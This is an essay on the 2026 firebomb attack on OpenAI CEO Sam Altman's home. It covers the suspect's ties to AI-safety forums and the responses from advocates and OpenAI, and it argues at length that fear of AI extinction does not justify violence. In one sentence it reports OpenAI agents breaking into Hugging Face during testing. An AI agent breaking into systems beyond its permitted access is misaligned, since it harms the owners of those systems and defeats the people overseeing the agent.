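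The defence blames mental illness. Public defender Diamond Ward says the suspect began seeing a psychiatrist in February. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* reports that in May a judge denied him bail, finding clear evidence that he was a danger to the public but accepting that he might be seriously ill. The ruling did not decide his guilt. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were investigating whether a woman who had phoned his hotel was an accomplice. They had not shown that she was.

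ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) covers a hearing on 8 July. Ward said afterwards that he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack. He has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion (treatment in place of prosecution), but his lawyers weren't seeking it for the time being. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to test whether there is enough evidence for a trial. As of the July hearing, no court had decided whether he carried out the attack, or why.

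Duffy writes in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that Moreno-Gama had posted in PauseAI's chat forum, which anyone can join, but wasn't a formal member of the group. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, counts 34 messages there, none of them an explicit call to violence. But in an exchange with the hosts of a podcast about AI, Moreno-Gama discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of a health insurance company. He also asked on the forum of another protest group, Stop AI, whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says it told him yes, and he stopped posting.

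Two days after the attack, police arrested two people over a gunshot near Altman's home. OpenAI said the incident had nothing to do with Altman. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* nevertheless presents it as a second attack on him and as part of a "new wave of political violence" from the AI safety movement.

### How advocates and OpenAI responded

PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, called the attack "the opposite of everything we stand for". Stop AI also said it was committed to nonviolence, and disclosed that it had removed its co-founders after they made "provocative statements regarding violence" in 2025. Mowshowitz condemned violence without exception as immoral and useless.

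Some of the people who cheered the attack had little to do with AI safety. Mowshowitz was most frightened by Instagram comments in which members of the public with no apparent interest in extinction encouraged another attempt.

OpenAI's responses differed in tone. Altman acknowledged that criticism of AI comes from "sincere concern" about the stakes and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", Local News Matters reports. The company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told the *San Francisco Standard* that some critiques of AI were "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas have consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected. He thought a few bad actors might have encouraged the violence, but that it was wrong to lump all critics together as "doomers" or suggest they shouldn't express their concerns. He softened his objection after reading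 Lehane's full remarks, because Lehane had also said that people have legitimate reasons to ask questions about AI.

Lehane's own chief executive signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so Lehane presumably didn't mean that every mention of extinction is irresponsible. He needed to say which critiques he meant.

### Does belief in extinction justify violence?

The Dossier accepts that advocates' condemnations seem sincere, but argues that their beliefs commit them to violence anyway:

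1. There is a serious chance that AI will kill everyone if companies keep building it.
2. The greater the harm, the more extreme the response it justifies.
3. Lawful campaigning is failing, or is too slow.
4. Violence against the people building AI is therefore justified.

This argument also needs the premise that violence would reduce the risk. Several companies in more than one country are building advanced AI, and each has investors and a large staff who would carry on without any one executive. OpenAI was still testing powerful agents three months after the attack, when the agents broke into Hugging Face. Violence would probably also make the work more dangerous. Advocates want AI companies to let in outside inspectors and allow staff to speak freely, and a company that fears for its employees' lives has reason to refuse both.

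Without that premise, large stakes don't support violence even for a strict utilitarian, who judges acts only by their results. Suppose an attack had a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing extinction, and a 1-in-100 chance of wrecking a treaty campaign that would otherwise have had a 20% chance of preventing it. The attack would add 0.1 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival and take away 0.2. Having eight billion lives at stake makes the attack worse, because the stakes multiply the harm as well as the benefit.

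Those numbers are invented, though, and an angry person could invent others. The evidence on how violence affects a cause is also mixed. Mowshowitz says that nothing hurts a cause more than violence, and The Dossier's use of the attack against the whole movement is an example of the damage. But Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies social movements, told Duffy that radical outbursts have sometimes made moderates more credible, and that the AI movement was gaining "visibility and leverage" even as people criticised its fringe. Experiments on radical flanks give some support to both views, but they involved acts such as destroying property, which are far less serious than attempted murder. An advocate who opposes violence only because it backfires would have to reconsider if McAdam were right.

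So the moral objection has to stand by itself. Critics sometimes say that advocates who call violence ineffective are admitting they would use it if it worked. Mowshowitz thinks this is absurd. He says people focus on effectiveness because nearly everyone already agrees that violence is immoral, and no one should have to recite every reason for not attacking people. He is right, but he also answers the critics directly, writing that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective". That statement sets the limit that The Dossier claims the movement lacks.

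People who believe that AI could cause extinction still have good reasons to reject violence. Their belief is a prediction, and it doesn't make them utilitarians. Someone can think the danger is enormous and also think that people have a right not to be killed, whatever others forecast. A utilitarian also has a reason to rule out killing, because people who feel desperate are poor judges of whether they have found the rare case that justifies it. Anyone who killed to prevent an AI catastrophe would be acting on risk estimates that differ between informed people by a factor of more than a hundred.

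If high stakes made it permissible to attack people, anyone who thinks the stakes are high could do so. The Dossier's argument would equally allow accelerationists, who think delay causes deaths, to attack the advocates. This isn't entirely hypothetical, since Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Gary Marcus said that an investor had called for violence against him.

Advocates' position on the use of force by governments is less simple. Mowshowitz makes an exception for force that the state uses to enforce the law, as almost everyone who isn't a pacifist does. But in the 2023 *Time* article that The Dossier cites, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country that hadn't joined the agreement banning it. That would be an act of war rather than ordinary law enforcement, and a critic can reasonably ask what limits would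 apply to it. Yudkowsky's proposal still doesn't give individuals permission to use violence, just as support for an army doesn't give them permission to attack a foreign embassy.

The Dossier asks what advocates will do if democracy proves too slow. Fournes has in effect answered that PauseAI will "double down" on "peaceful, lawful advocacy". This answer is consistent but uncomfortable, because an advocate who gives it has to accept that lawful campaigning might fail and that the result might be terrible.

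### Did the warnings cause the attack?

When critics blame the attack on extinction warnings, they may mean that the warnings are false, that advocates phrase them irresponsibly, or that the warnings caused someone to commit a crime. Evidence for one of these claims needn't support the others. A disturbed person can act on a true warning as easily as on a false one, so the attack isn't evidence either way about whether AI is dangerous. We can read a warning to judge whether it is phrased responsibly. To show that it caused the attack, we would need to know what Moreno-Gama would have done if he had never come across it.

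The evidence so far doesn't settle the question. Mowshowitz points out that we don't know how far PauseAI's rhetoric influenced Moreno-Gama and how far beliefs he already had drew him to its forum. If he was psychotic, he might have fixated on some other fear in a world without AI. But the warnings may also have made AI the focus of his illness, and the news may have led him to choose his target. Dated messages showing when he first thought of violence, and what he had been reading, would help distinguish these explanations.

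Someone can also help cause an act without being to blame for it. If a newspaper accurately reports that a factory is poisoning a river, and a reader then sets fire to the factory, the report is one of the causes, but few people would say the newspaper shouldn't have published it. We would judge the newspaper differently if it had called the manager a child-killer and printed his address.

Other attacks have had different motives. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone reportedly fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman whose district had just had a data centre approved, and left a note that read "no data centers". The note didn't mention extinction. Mowshowitz adds that threats and violence against American public figures have increased in general, which needs an explanation that doesn't involve AI.

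### Research on apocalyptic belief and violence

In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026), Jordyn Abrams makes the most careful case against apocalyptic language. She argues that people who believe the end is near become more tolerant of risk and more willing to support extreme acts, because ordinary moral rules no longer seem to apply. Her examples include the terrorist group Islamic State, white supremacists who want to hasten the collapse of society, and Ted Kaczynski, who carried out a bombing campaign against modern technology for nearly 20 years.

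Her essay is an opinion piece, and all of its examples are people who turned violent. To know whether apocalyptic belief makes violence more likely, we would also need to count the believers who stayed peaceful. Abrams herself cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said that "we are living in the end times". Almost none of those roughly 100 million adults attack anyone. Islamic State and the white supremacists in her examples also welcome the catastrophe they predict, whereas AI safety advocates are trying to prevent theirs.

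The Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, are a closer parallel. According to Abrams, the group's leader, Ziz LaSota, came out of the rationalist community, where worry about AI is common, and grew to see violence as a way to stop AI. Abrams notes that LaSota doesn't represent that community. The case shows that someone can both fear AI and be willing to kill, but not how often this happens.

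In experiments published in 2014, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe found that mildly violent metaphors, such as "fighting" for a cause, increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults. This is a reason to be careful about phrasing, but the experiments didn't test talk of extinction, and they measured attitudes rather than violent behaviour.

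Opinions about violence are also hard to measure. Mowshowitz fears that polls now show large parts of the public tolerating it. In 2022 Sean Westwood and colleagues found that inattentive respondents and vague questions had inflated such results. With clearer questions and attentive respondents, the typical estimate of support for partisan violence fell from 18.5% to 2.9%. That is still more than seven million American adults, but nearly all respondents wanted the authorities to charge anyone who committed such an act.

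### Describing a danger, naming a murderer and asking for a law

Abrams wants AI leaders to be open about risks and to rely on "facts and not fear". But some facts are frightening. If an engineer has good evidence that a bridge will collapse, even a calm report will scare the people who use the bridge. Her advice works better as a rule about wording than about which dangers advocates may mention.

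An advocate could say three quite different things about an invented executive's company:

- "This company is building something that could kill everyone."
- "The man who runs it is a mass murderer."
- "Please ask your senator to support a treaty that would stop companies from building it."

The statement about the company describes a danger, and listeners can ask for the evidence. The statement doesn't suggest that hurting anybody would help. Calling the executive a mass murderer adds no evidence. It is also false, since he hasn't killed anyone and probably doesn't intend to, and it directs listeners' anger at one man with a home and a family. The request for a treaty gives frightened listeners something useful to do. Advocates who only describe the danger leave listeners to work out their own response, so it is safer to ask for the treaty in the same speech.

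Mowshowitz asks advocates to stop calling people "murderers" or "evil", and to stop saying that AI companies brought violence on themselves or that violence is the inevitable result of not stopping them, even if they think such statements are accurate. Advocates of candour will dislike being asked to withhold a sincere opinion, but they can condemn what an executive does without labelling him and still tell listeners nearly everything they need to know. Mowshowitz also cites the writer Andy Masley, who urges caution in describing particular people and draws a parallel with abortion. Millions of people believe that abortion kills children and never hurt anyone, but some doctors were murdered after campaigners had named them as killers.

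No experiment has compared these ways of talking about AI, so the case for Mowshowitz's list rests on judgement. But advocates lose little by following it, and a single person who takes "murderer" literally could do irreparable harm.

Advocates also have to decide how to respond to people who are already thinking of violence. Stop AI was right to answer Moreno-Gama's question as it did, but it then lost track of him. Fournes wants peaceful movements to "stay on top of what's happening", because darker movements could emerge. A moderator who gets a question like Moreno-Gama's could also ask why the person wants to know, encourage them to get help if they seem unwell, and call the police if they make a threat.
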